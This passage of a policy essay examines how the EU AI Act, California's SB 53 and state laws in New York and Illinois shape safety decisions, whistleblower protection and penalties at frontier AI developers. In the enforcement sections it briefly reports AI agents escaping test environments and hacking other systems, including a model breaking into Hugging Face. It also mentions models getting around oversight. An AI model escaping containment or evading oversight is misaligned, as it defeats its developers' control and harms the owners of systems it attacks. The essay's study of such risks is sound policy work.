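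Suppose a regulator would have a 5% chance of proving that the company ignored a warning if there were no record, and a 20% chance if there were one. The record would raise the expected fine from $30 million, which is less than the cost of waiting, to $120 million, which is more, even though the fine itself is no larger. The record may also affect the conversation at the time, because the product lead has to write down a reason next to their own name, and "we had promised investors the 30th" would look terrible after an accident.

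This works only if the record contains the warning and someone eventually reads it. In the engineer's case, the model passed the automated tests, so if the company keeps only the score, its records will make the launch look justified. Managers who know that a regulator may read their messages can have awkward conversations by phone instead. Employees may also be wary of writing things down, particularly after the dismissals at OpenAI. A law that relies on records would need to let staff add their objections and protect those who do.

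### When the engineer speaks

The engineer has a calculation to make as well. If only the result matters, it is worth speaking up when

chance of success × value of success > personal cost.

Suppose the engineer would personally give up $50,000 to see the test happen, and that asking for two weeks to run it brings a 20% chance of losing a promotion worth $40,000, an expected cost of $8,000. If the chance of getting the two weeks is 10%, the expected benefit of asking is $5,000, so the engineer keeps quiet.

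A legal duty to test thoroughly can raise the chance that the engineer's request succeeds, because it gives the company's lawyers a reason to support the engineer and the chief executive a reason to listen. If that chance rises from 10% to 30%, the expected value of asking is $15,000, which exceeds the $8,000 personal cost, so the engineer speaks. A law against retaliation reduces the personal cost instead. If it halves that cost to $4,000, the engineer speaks even at the original 10%, when the expected value of asking is $5,000.

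Protection does little for an engineer who expects to be ignored. At a 1% chance of success, asking is worth $500, which is less than the $4,000 it still costs with protection. An engineer on a work visa may stand to lose many times more than a colleague and need much stronger protection before speaking up makes sense.

Some people would speak anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo put most of his family's wealth at risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which suggests that the formula leaves out how much some employees mind keeping quiet. A mandate could make others less likely to speak. Some of the product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed assumed that another team had already checked the product, and a large compliance function would make that assumption more tempting.

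### What happens when only launches count

A willing engineer and a worried executive still have to divide their time among tasks, and their pay affects how they do it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what an employer should do when someone has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. They started with a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

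In their model, an employee divides attention among tasks, and giving more to one makes it harder to attend to the others. The employee will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how the employer wants that work divided. So on a fixed salary, a product lead might spend 35 hours a week on the launch and 15 on safety because the company asked for that split.

Then the company adds a bonus for progress towards the launch. Each hour the lead moves from safety to the launch now earns extra pay, so in the simplest version of the model, the lead moves all 15 hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even though it could measure and reward the other task.

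Some real product leads would keep doing safety work out of conscience, but the result explains how a company can neglect safety without anyone deciding to. The performance reviews described to Rakova and colleagues did not count responsible AI work, and many companies judged the same employees on revenue.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. A company that can't measure safety well could cut its launch bonuses. Instead of changing pay, it could also forbid launches until the tests are finished, so that nobody gains by rushing past them. A legal mandate can impose that rule on every company at once.

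They also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong bonuses only for the first. This is a reasonable argument for a separate safety team whose pay doesn't depend on launches. But a separate team can't easily add precautions that the product team left out of the design, and splitting the jobs doesn't give anyone the power to delay a launch.

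A legal duty can also shift safety work toward the tasks it enforces and away from others. Suppose a safety team spends 100 hours on each model, 40 on standard tests and reports and 60 on looking for unknown dangers. A new law then sets penalties for failing to file the reports. The company increases the team's time by 30%, to 130 hours, but the tests and reports now take 100, which leaves 30 hours to look for unknown dangers, half as many as before.

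People can also cheat on what the law measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her classes the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. A developer could cheat in a similar way by training a model on the questions in a required safety test. Under a law that counts only automated tests, the engineer who distrusts a passing score would be asking for two weeks of work that the law doesn't require.

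Under the model, penalties for missing reports should be smaller if reports are a poor measure of safety. That conflicts with the penalty arithmetic, under which fines should be large. A regulator can satisfy both only by imposing the large fine for something more closely tied to safety, such as launching an AI system while a serious warning remains uninvestigated. Enforcing such a rule takes more judgement than counting reports, and executives would find it harder to estimate the chance of a penalty.

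### Are AI companies simply profit maximisers?

Some advocates of regulation think that what happens inside an AI company hardly matters. They argue that frontier AI requires enormous sums from investors and large technology companies that expect a return, so a developer that gives up too much profit for safety will lose its funding, chips and staff to one that doesn't. On this view, companies keep their safety frameworks and listen to conscientious engineers only while doing so barely reduces their profits, and only outside constraints can change what they do.

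The sums are large, with roughly 40% of the US stock market tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Several developers have weakened their pledges to pause, much as this argument predicts. Economic theory also supports part of the argument. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* recounts how Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 that the value of being first can weaken a developer's incentive to be safe.

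Profit gives AI developers a reason to do some safety work. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The agencies bear the cost when the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, so they will pay more for a safer model. But the agencies and the developer bargain over the price, so the developer captures only part of the value of its safety work. If $10 million of safety work would save the agencies $15 million and the developer could capture half of that, it would earn only $7.5 million and wouldn't do the work, even though the developer and agencies together would gain $5 million.

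In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment if it requires more than companies already do, and otherwise has no effect. A stricter standard also cuts profits and could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, so it applies better to harms like bad legal advice than to risks like biological weapons. Still, it supports the view that market pressure alone will leave some worthwhile safety work undone.

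The claim that insiders have little influence is weaker. After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, which helped overturn the decision in less than a week. Supporters of the claim often cite the board's failure to keep Altman out, but that failure was partly due to the staff's influence. The staff used that influence to bring back a chief executive, and the profit motive doesn't rule out their using it to get a model tested.

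A company that cares only about profit still has to attract scarce researchers, and some of them care about safety. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this effect a "Race to the Top". He has an obvious interest in believing in it and gives no figures, but the effect doesn't depend on any company being willing to sacrifice profit.

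Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to fit to either view. A sceptic could explain it as good business because it made Anthropic look responsible to customers and recruits, but explaining every expensive safety measure as marketing would make the theory impossible to disprove. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that competition limits how much a company can spend on safety, and people inside the company decide how much of that amount to spend. If so, staff at the imaginary developer might win a $5 million test fairly often and a $77 million delay occasionally, but would have little hope of winning a $769 million delay without a law.

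If AI companies were pure profit maximisers, regulators would depend on insiders even more. Such a company would compare the cost of waiting with the expected fine and skip the tests whenever the chance of a penalty was below 13%. Regulators seldom see a skipped test themselves, but engineers do, and their willingness to report it helps determine whether the chance of a penalty is 12% or 20%.

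## What do AI laws now require inside the company?

Four sets of rules cover how frontier developers manage severe risks: the European Union's AI Act, with its code of practice, and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. All rely mainly on management-based regulation, which requires a company to write and follow its own risk plan within general guidelines. Directive regulation would instead set out the specific measures a company must take, such as two weeks of tests by outside biologists.

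Whether a law helps an engineer get those two weeks therefore depends on its details. It could help by making somebody responsible for the risk, requiring resources for safety work, giving someone the power to delay a release, protecting employees who object, or setting a penalty large enough for executives to care about.

### Which companies, and from when

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. Most of the detail is in the code of practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can show that they obey the Act by following it. Others must show this another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and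 OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

California passed its law first, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties, including writing a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded company with little revenue can therefore train a frontier model without having to write a safety framework.

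New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that borrows heavily from those of the other two states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires annual independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all of them.

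| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who is responsible? | Four roles, from the board down | Left to the company | Left to the company, apart from contacts for the regulator | As in New York, but auditors assess senior staff's authority |
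| Are resources required? | Yes, including computing power | No | No | No |
| Can anyone delay a release? | The company must not proceed if it judges the risk unacceptable | Only as the company's framework provides | Only as the company's framework provides | Only as the company's framework provides |
| Are objectors protected? | Partly in the code, and under a separate EU directive | Yes | Not in the Act itself | Yes |
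| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Responsibility and resources

Only the code's Safety and Security chapter (European Commission, 2025) sets out who should do what inside a company. It divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities and presumes that a large company has allocated them properly if it roughly follows this pattern.

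| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Managing the risk itself | Executives who run research or product development, and the managers under them |
| Supporting and monitoring that work, including risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
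| Assuring the board that the arrangements work | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

In the engineer's company, the executive who oversees the research lead would then be responsible for the model's dangers as well as its performance. The engineer could also go to a risk officer whose job doesn't depend on the launch, though the code doesn't give that officer a veto.

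Signatories also promise that their management will oversee the allocation of resources, including staff, money, information and computing power, to the people with these responsibilities. None of the state laws has a similar provision. The resources have to be "appropriate", which the code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. This definition would probably not have settled the dispute over OpenAI's Superalignment team, since OpenAI could have argued that a much smaller share than 20% was appropriate.

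However, a signatory must describe the resources of its internal testing teams in a report on each model. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. By comparing reports, officials could see whether one developer gives its testers a small fraction of the resources its rivals provide, and ask why.

California requires a large developer to describe in its framework the "internal governance practices" it uses to carry the framework out, but the developer can do this without naming a responsible executive. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a registration form with three named contacts. The main contact's legal duty is to receive inquiries from the government, so a company could give the role to a junior lawyer.

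Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation.

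That phrase comes close to describing the engineer's problem. An auditor who found that the head of safety could only advise, and that the chief executive regularly overruled the advice, would have good reason to include this in the report. The company must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, though it can redact trade secrets and security details. But the auditor can't order the company to give the head of safety more authority. The law also doesn't define "empowerment", so a cautious auditor might only check that the person has a suitable title and reports to somebody senior.

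### Who can stop a release

Under the code, a signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again. This is a duty to delay, but the company sets the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them.

But the code requires the company to justify its criteria and include a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in its tests. One weakness the code mentions is "under-elicitation", where testers fail to bring out everything the model can do. This is why the engineer distrusts the passing score. The code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so a set of automated scores may not be enough.

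The engineer could therefore ask how large the safety margin is and what evidence supports it. If the chief executive launches anyway, the company must send the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and how it made the decision. The report is normally due by the day of the launch, but the AI Office can let a company acting in good faith send the full version up to 15 business days later. The company doesn't have to wait for approval to launch. Having to write the report might persuade an executive to run another test, but the AI Office could also receive it after millions of people have started using the model.

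By contrast, the three state laws make a company's existing decision rights enforceable without changing who has them. Each requires a large developer to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it reviews test results when deciding whether to deploy a model, and to comply with that framework. If the framework requires a safety committee to approve every release, launching without its approval breaks the law. But if under the framework the committee only advises and the chief executive decides, the chief executive can legally ignore the advice.

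A company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it. It could arguably drop an inconvenient test, launch a model, and publish the change afterwards, within the 30 days. That might be risky while the old framework was still on its website, because the laws also forbid materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework.

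The federal government influenced American release dates in the summer of 2026 more than any of these laws did. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic both got the government's go-ahead before releasing their latest models widely, after Anthropic had faced export controls over a way to bypass its model's safeguards. The administration called its process voluntary and said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. Such pressure can delay a launch, but it doesn't give an engineer a rule to cite, and officials can apply it to one company and not another.

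### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's safety committee has explicit power to stop a release, and it got that power through state supervision of charities. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that seeks profit but also has a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have sued to block the change.

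OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in December 2024, would have limited the nonprofit to philanthropy, with no explicit role in AI safety, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain. Under the final version of October 2025, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% of the company and can appoint members of its board, CalMatters (2025) reported. It also keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can oversee and review the development of OpenAI's technology. The Delaware attorney general said the committee can also stop the release of a new product, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

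A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's board to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders, on safety and security issues. Directors of an ordinary company might worry that shareholders would object to an expensive delay, but OpenAI's directors can answer that they weren't allowed to consider the expense.

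The Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that, within a year, the nonprofit's board must have at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board, one of whom must be the chair of the safety committee. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes, which makes it harder to weaken the committee quietly.

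Critics doubted that any of this would matter much. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. OpenAI did not answer when CalMatters asked how it would protect the foundation's independence. Only two of the foundation's directors have to be independent of the company's board, so most of them can sit on both boards.

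No public report shows that the committee has used its power. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems cited the company's own standard. A committee can influence executives without giving an order, since they may delay a model themselves rather than have the committee stop it. But outsiders couldn't distinguish that kind of influence from a committee that never objected to anything.

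The case does show that officials can change who has the authority to stop a launch, which none of the state AI laws is meant to do. The officials had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed them not to object. Anthropic and Google never had to ask for such permission, so officials can't easily use the same method with other companies.

### Which employees the laws protect

California's law has the most detailed protection for employees. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" for reporting certain dangers, or from using a contract to prevent the report. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. An engineer who tests whether models can help with biological weapons almost certainly qualifies.

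It is less clear whether the law protects other employees. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a court could read the definition of a covered employee broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, or so narrowly that it includes only part of the safety team. The law does not cover contractors, although companies often hire them to attack models to find weaknesses. It also does not cover outside firms that evaluate models.

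A covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety may report it, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Institute complains that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. A cyberattack of any size that a person directed the model to carry out would not qualify either, because the definition covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight.

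California's general whistleblower law protects all employees, covered or not, who report a violation of SB 53. For example, a product manager could tell the attorney general that the company had skipped a test its framework required. This is probably the more useful protection, because it is much easier to show that a company skipped a required test than that a model might kill more than 50 people.

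This section protects a report only if it goes to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or the public, so it does not protect employees who resign and publish an open letter, even if everything in the letter is true.

Large developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director the report accuses.

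This gives the engineer a slow way to bypass the product lead and the research lead. If the engineer files a report two weeks before a launch, the first update may arrive two weeks after the launch, and the directors may not hear about the report until two months after that. The channel suits a lasting problem, such as a test the company keeps skipping, much better than a disagreement over one launch date. The engineer's doubts about a passing score also may not amount to a specific and substantial danger.

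An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause for the law to protect them from retaliation. The Institute points out that someone with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this section if the company punished them.

The law favours the employee in court more than usual. Once an employee shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues and award legal fees if the employee wins. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the employee's lawsuit is the bigger risk for a company.

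Illinois protects a similar group of employees from January 2027 and requires the same kind of anonymous channel, but its AI law doesn't include California's rule on the burden of proof. New York's AI law has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law may protect an engineer better in some ways, because it covers contractors and reports of a serious danger to even one person. In Europe, the code lists a ban on retaliation against people who give information to the authorities as one example of a healthy risk culture. An employee who only disagrees with a manager has to rely on the code's looser language about allowing staff to challenge decisions.

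In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, joined senators from both parties in proposing national protections through the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Boguslaw, writing in The American Prospect, reported that the bill would strike down restrictive non-disclosure agreements and give employees who suffered retaliation their jobs back with back pay. Some whistleblowers could also receive money. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, and Axios reported in July 2026 that lawmakers had not passed any comprehensive AI safety legislation. For now, an employee's protection depends a good deal on the state they work in.

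### Models that never leave the company

A company can use a model internally without ever releasing it, for example to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined how the European, Californian and New York rules treat such models. They found gaps in what the rules cover, how often companies must reassess a model and what regulators can find out.

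Unreleased models may be riskier than the ones on sale. Companies often let their researchers use versions that comply with any request, and may give a model access to private code or let it start training runs. Customers and outside researchers can't report problems with a model they have never seen.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it also counts a company's own use as putting a system into service. Kwon and Casper argue that this leaves the boundary between development and use unclear, because a model that automates AI research is both doing useful work and helping to develop new models. The code covers a model's whole life, but the detailed report to the AI Office is due only when a company puts the model on the market. For a model kept in-house, regulators mostly see a general description of the company's procedures.

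In California and New York, a large developer's framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also cover how the company reviews test results before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. A company could reasonably take it to mean use by most of its staff, while a regulator might apply it to ten researchers running the model day and night.

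Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, unless they have arranged another schedule. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can change a lot between summaries. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it a little more each day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do far more, even though no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. The next summary gives officials the company's conclusions but not the test data behind them.

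Illinois's law, which came after their paper, should help with that last problem. Its auditors will have access to unredacted material and must check compliance with the whole framework, including the part on internal use. But they will visit only once a year. Kwon and Casper compare this kind of oversight with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

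Reporting rules have a similar gap. Suppose a model under test breaks into another company's computers, injures nobody and does a few million dollars of damage. Under the state laws, this would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that greatly raised the risk of catastrophe. The European code would require a signatory to report a serious breach of this kind within five days. The difference matters because an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test, before customers had the model.

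### Penalties and enforcement so far

The American fines are small. New York's original law allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but lawmakers cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported. They may have done so partly because complying or paying the fines would cost them little.

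A company might break one of these laws several times in a single launch, for instance by skipping a required test and then making a false statement about it. Each violation could bring a separate fine, but only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations of their AI laws.

European penalties are much larger. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could use its powers only from 2 August 2026. These include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can now also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the imaginary developer, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

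The Commission may soon use some of these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly asked them in the autumn how they contain and test their models.

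The outcome may depend on the boundary that Kwon and Casper found unclear. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could act against a developer for selling a dangerous model but not for letting one escape during a test. Otherwise, an engineer who wants safer test systems can cite the threat of a very large fine.

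California does not appear to have announced any penalties in SB 53's first eleven months. That could mean companies are complying, officials are still investigating, or nobody has noticed violations. The state has no register of the developers the law covers. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only one large frontier developer, OpenAI, from public information.

From 1 January 2027, California's emergency services office must report every year on the safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from covered employees. Both will combine the cases and remove names. Even a count of employee reports would show whether employees are using the law, though not whether any of them got the extra testing they wanted.

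## Does AI regulation move budgets and strengthen advocates?

The new laws on frontier developers have had little time to change anything, so most direct evidence on how companies respond to AI regulation comes from earlier studies of quite different firms. The study with the strongest design is an experiment from August 2019, when a general AI law was only a bill in the US Congress.

### Four messages about regulation

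*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reading about regulation changes what American managers want to do with AI. An early version by the same four researchers, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), describes the experiment at length. They recruited people in health care, retail and transport through an online survey company and kept 1,245 of 2,610 responses, dropping anyone who wasn't a manager, worked at a business with fewer than 50 employees, finished implausibly fast or admitted to not paying full attention.

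Every manager first read that some companies were already profiting from AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the managers to five groups of about equal size. A control group read that managers would need to think about AI's safety, privacy, bias and transparency. The other four groups each read about one kind of regulation instead, and their answers differed from the control group's as follows.

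| What the managers read about | Importance they gave to safety | Business processes in which they would use AI | Share of the AI budget they would spend on strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proposed general law on AI | Higher | About 16% fewer | 3 points higher |
| The federal agency that regulates their industry | Higher | No clear change | 2.2 points higher |
| Existing law, such as liability for negligence | Higher | Fewer | 2.7 points higher |
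| California's consumer privacy law | Higher | Fewer | No change |

The result for safety is the most consistent, since all four messages led managers to give it more weight. The control group had also read about safety, so the difference probably comes from the mention of regulation rather than a reminder that AI can cause accidents. Managers gave more weight to bias and transparency only after reading about their own industry's agency, and no message made them care more about layoffs. *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' summary for the think tank Brookings, suggests that managers respond more readily to harms they can measure. That tendency would help an engineer who wants to count accidents more than one who worries that a model might someday help someone make a pathogen.

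The researchers asked each manager to divide an imaginary AI budget among six categories. On average, managers gave 14.6% to strategy, or $146,000 of a $1 million budget. The message about a general law would add about $30,000 to that amount. Most of the extra money came from training employees to use AI and from buying AI software.

But the extra $30,000 for strategy wouldn't necessarily go to safety. In the 2019 version, the category covers developing an AI strategy that fits the company's overall business strategy. A manager could spend the money on safety reviews or on a consultant who works out which AI products would be most profitable. The experiment had no category for safety work, so it can't show that regulation would increase its budget.

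The total AI budget didn't clearly change either. Some managers seemed to have answered in thousands of dollars, so the researchers also analyzed the data without answers below $10,000. In that analysis, the group that read about its industry's agency planned a budget about 38% larger than the control group's, though the statistical evidence was borderline. This is weak evidence that regulation brings in new money, because the result depends on which answers the researchers leave out.

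Some of the smaller shifts may also be due to chance. Six budget categories and four messages produce 24 comparisons, and about one of them would meet the usual standard for statistical significance even if the messages had no effect. Strategy spending rose after the message about a general law by enough to meet that standard, but its rise after the message about existing law met only a looser one.

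Managers also planned to hire more managers, most clearly after reading about existing law or the privacy law, but their plans for technical staff did not clearly change. Lee and colleagues concluded that regulation makes companies "think". This could help at an AI company if the new managers had the authority to delay a launch, but an engineer short of testers and computing power could also have to persuade one more manager.

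These changes are hard to attribute to a fear of penalties, because transport managers in the second group moved money to strategy even after reading that the road safety agency wanted to remove unnecessary barriers to self-driving vehicles. There were fewer than 50 of these managers, but their answers suggest that mentioning a regulator may be enough to make managers plan, even if the regulator promises to interfere less.

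The researchers also asked managers who was mainly responsible for ethical problems with AI at their business. About 39% chose managers, 21% the companies that sold the AI, 17% engineers and 17% the government. Reading about regulation made managers worry more about safety but generally didn't change these answers.

### Buying AI and building it

The survey took the managers about seven minutes, and they could say safety was very important without having to take computing power from a colleague or tell investors that a product would be late. Product teams also told Ali and colleagues that they cared about responsible AI, but they ran out of time for it before the launch.

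Also, most of these managers worked for companies that use AI in some other business. A hospital group worried about new rules can use AI for fewer tasks and still treat patients. OpenAI and Anthropic make their money from AI, so their equivalent would be to train or sell fewer models. When managers in the experiment spent less on AI software, they reduced the revenue of companies that develop AI.

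The budgets were also small. The typical manager reported an AI budget of around $13,000 for the following year, although some probably answered in thousands of dollars. No manager in the survey had to choose between funding a safety test and funding a training run on a large computing cluster.

Brookings raises the possibility that regulation slows companies that use AI but still pushes developers to invest in neglected work. The experiment can't test this because it did not study AI developers separately.

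The results for larger firms may be a little more relevant. It was mainly businesses with less than $10 million in revenue that cut back on AI after reading about regulation. Larger ones responded most to the reminder of existing law, which made their managers want to spend more on strategy and hire more managers. A large company has more to lose in a lawsuit, and its managers may take a law that already applies more seriously than a bill that might never pass. After reading about the general law, managers at larger firms also moved money from computing and data to hiring people to run AI systems. An advocate at a frontier developer might want a similar shift from chips to people, but people hired to run AI systems wouldn't necessarily test them for danger.

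### Start-ups that already followed a privacy law

Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI Development*, asked 3,790 AI start-ups what they had already done and received 225 responses between January and March 2021. The companies had 36 employees on average, and almost half had fewer than 11. In the main sample of 160, 58% had written a set of AI principles. Because of these principles, 23% had turned down business, 21% had stopped using some of their training data and 7% had dismissed an employee.

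Many of the start-ups had experience with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. These start-ups were 24 percentage points more likely than the others to have AI principles, after the researchers adjusted for size and location. They were also 18 points more likely to have dropped training data because of their principles and 14 points more likely to have trained staff to recognise bias.

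Dropping training data is better evidence than a survey answer about what matters, because it can delay a product or make it worse. But Bessen and colleagues counted a company as experienced if it had created a position for GDPR compliance, moved resources to compliance or deleted data because of GDPR. Some companies may therefore have qualified as experienced by deleting data, then reported the same deletion as a result of their principles. If so, part of the 18 points comes from how the researchers defined experience.

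The response rate was only 6%, and a founder who is proud of the company's principles may be more willing to answer questions about them. The researchers tried to correct for differences in age and location between companies that answered and those that didn't, but they couldn't measure pride. It is also possible that a founder who cares about privacy would both follow the GDPR carefully and write AI principles, without either causing the other.

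Start-ups that shared data with a large technology firm such as Microsoft or Google were 23 percentage points more likely to have AI principles, nearly the same difference as for start-ups with GDPR experience. They were also 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of their principles. The large firms may have demanded better behaviour from the start-ups, or may have preferred partners that already behaved well.

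The researchers found no significant difference between the GDPR's effects on American and European start-ups. This makes it more plausible that the EU's AI Act could change what developers do in California. The finding doesn't show how power would shift inside a large company, because the founder of a ten-person firm can usually hear a concern and act on it the same day.

### When a lawyer supports the request

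The interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues come closest to showing how a rule can help employees who lack authority. The researchers spoke to staff at eight companies between February and July 2023, while European governments were still negotiating the AI Act. Half of the 26 interviewees described taking guidance from legal and policy staff and choosing their work partly by regulatory risk. Seven had told product teams that ethics work could help the company avoid expensive lawsuits.

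Ahlawat and colleagues concluded that preparing for regulation was the most effective way to change what product teams did. One interviewee recommended using the legal department as an arbitrator, because if a single lawyer says that a law requires something, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement".

Staff without a lawyer's support could be ignored even at companies with proper procedures. One applied scientist was told "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think" after joining a major project three months before launch. The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release rules.

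A lawyer may have more influence than an ethics worker because legal risk is easier to describe. The lawyer can name the regulator that might investigate and estimate the fine or the damage to the company's reputation, while the ethics worker often has to predict a harm that might never happen and justify a delay to prevent it. Some companies had created teams to document their models or make their advertising systems fairer because privacy and civil rights laws covered those subjects.

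A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem posed no near-term legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". The usual alternative to citing legal risk was to present the problem as poor product quality, but this worked badly when the problem affected few users. One engineer wanted to improve local civic content on a platform, but the product team thought it involved too few users to affect the team's main goals.

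Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can release. Staff do the ethics work that satisfies a regulator or improves the product, but struggle to do much more.

Compliance can take staff away from other safety work. Three interviewees said that legal duties now made up much of their teams' goals, leaving too few resources for work such as explaining a model's decisions to users. One thought the team was now doing the right thing for the company but not for the people who would use its products.

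Even legal arguments often led only to measuring a problem, not to changing the product. The interviewees had much more control over finding problems than over fixing them, since measuring bias doesn't stop a product team from launching. Several of them thought this was appropriate because product managers knew more about the other considerations. Ahlawat and colleagues expect that laws with clear standards and penalties would give ethics teams more power over decisions. This prediction is reasonable, but the interviews took place too early to test it.

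The evidence also comes from only one side. The researchers didn't set out to interview lawyers, and they didn't ask the product teams whether a legal argument had changed their minds. A product lead might have agreed to a request because a customer had already made the same complaint.

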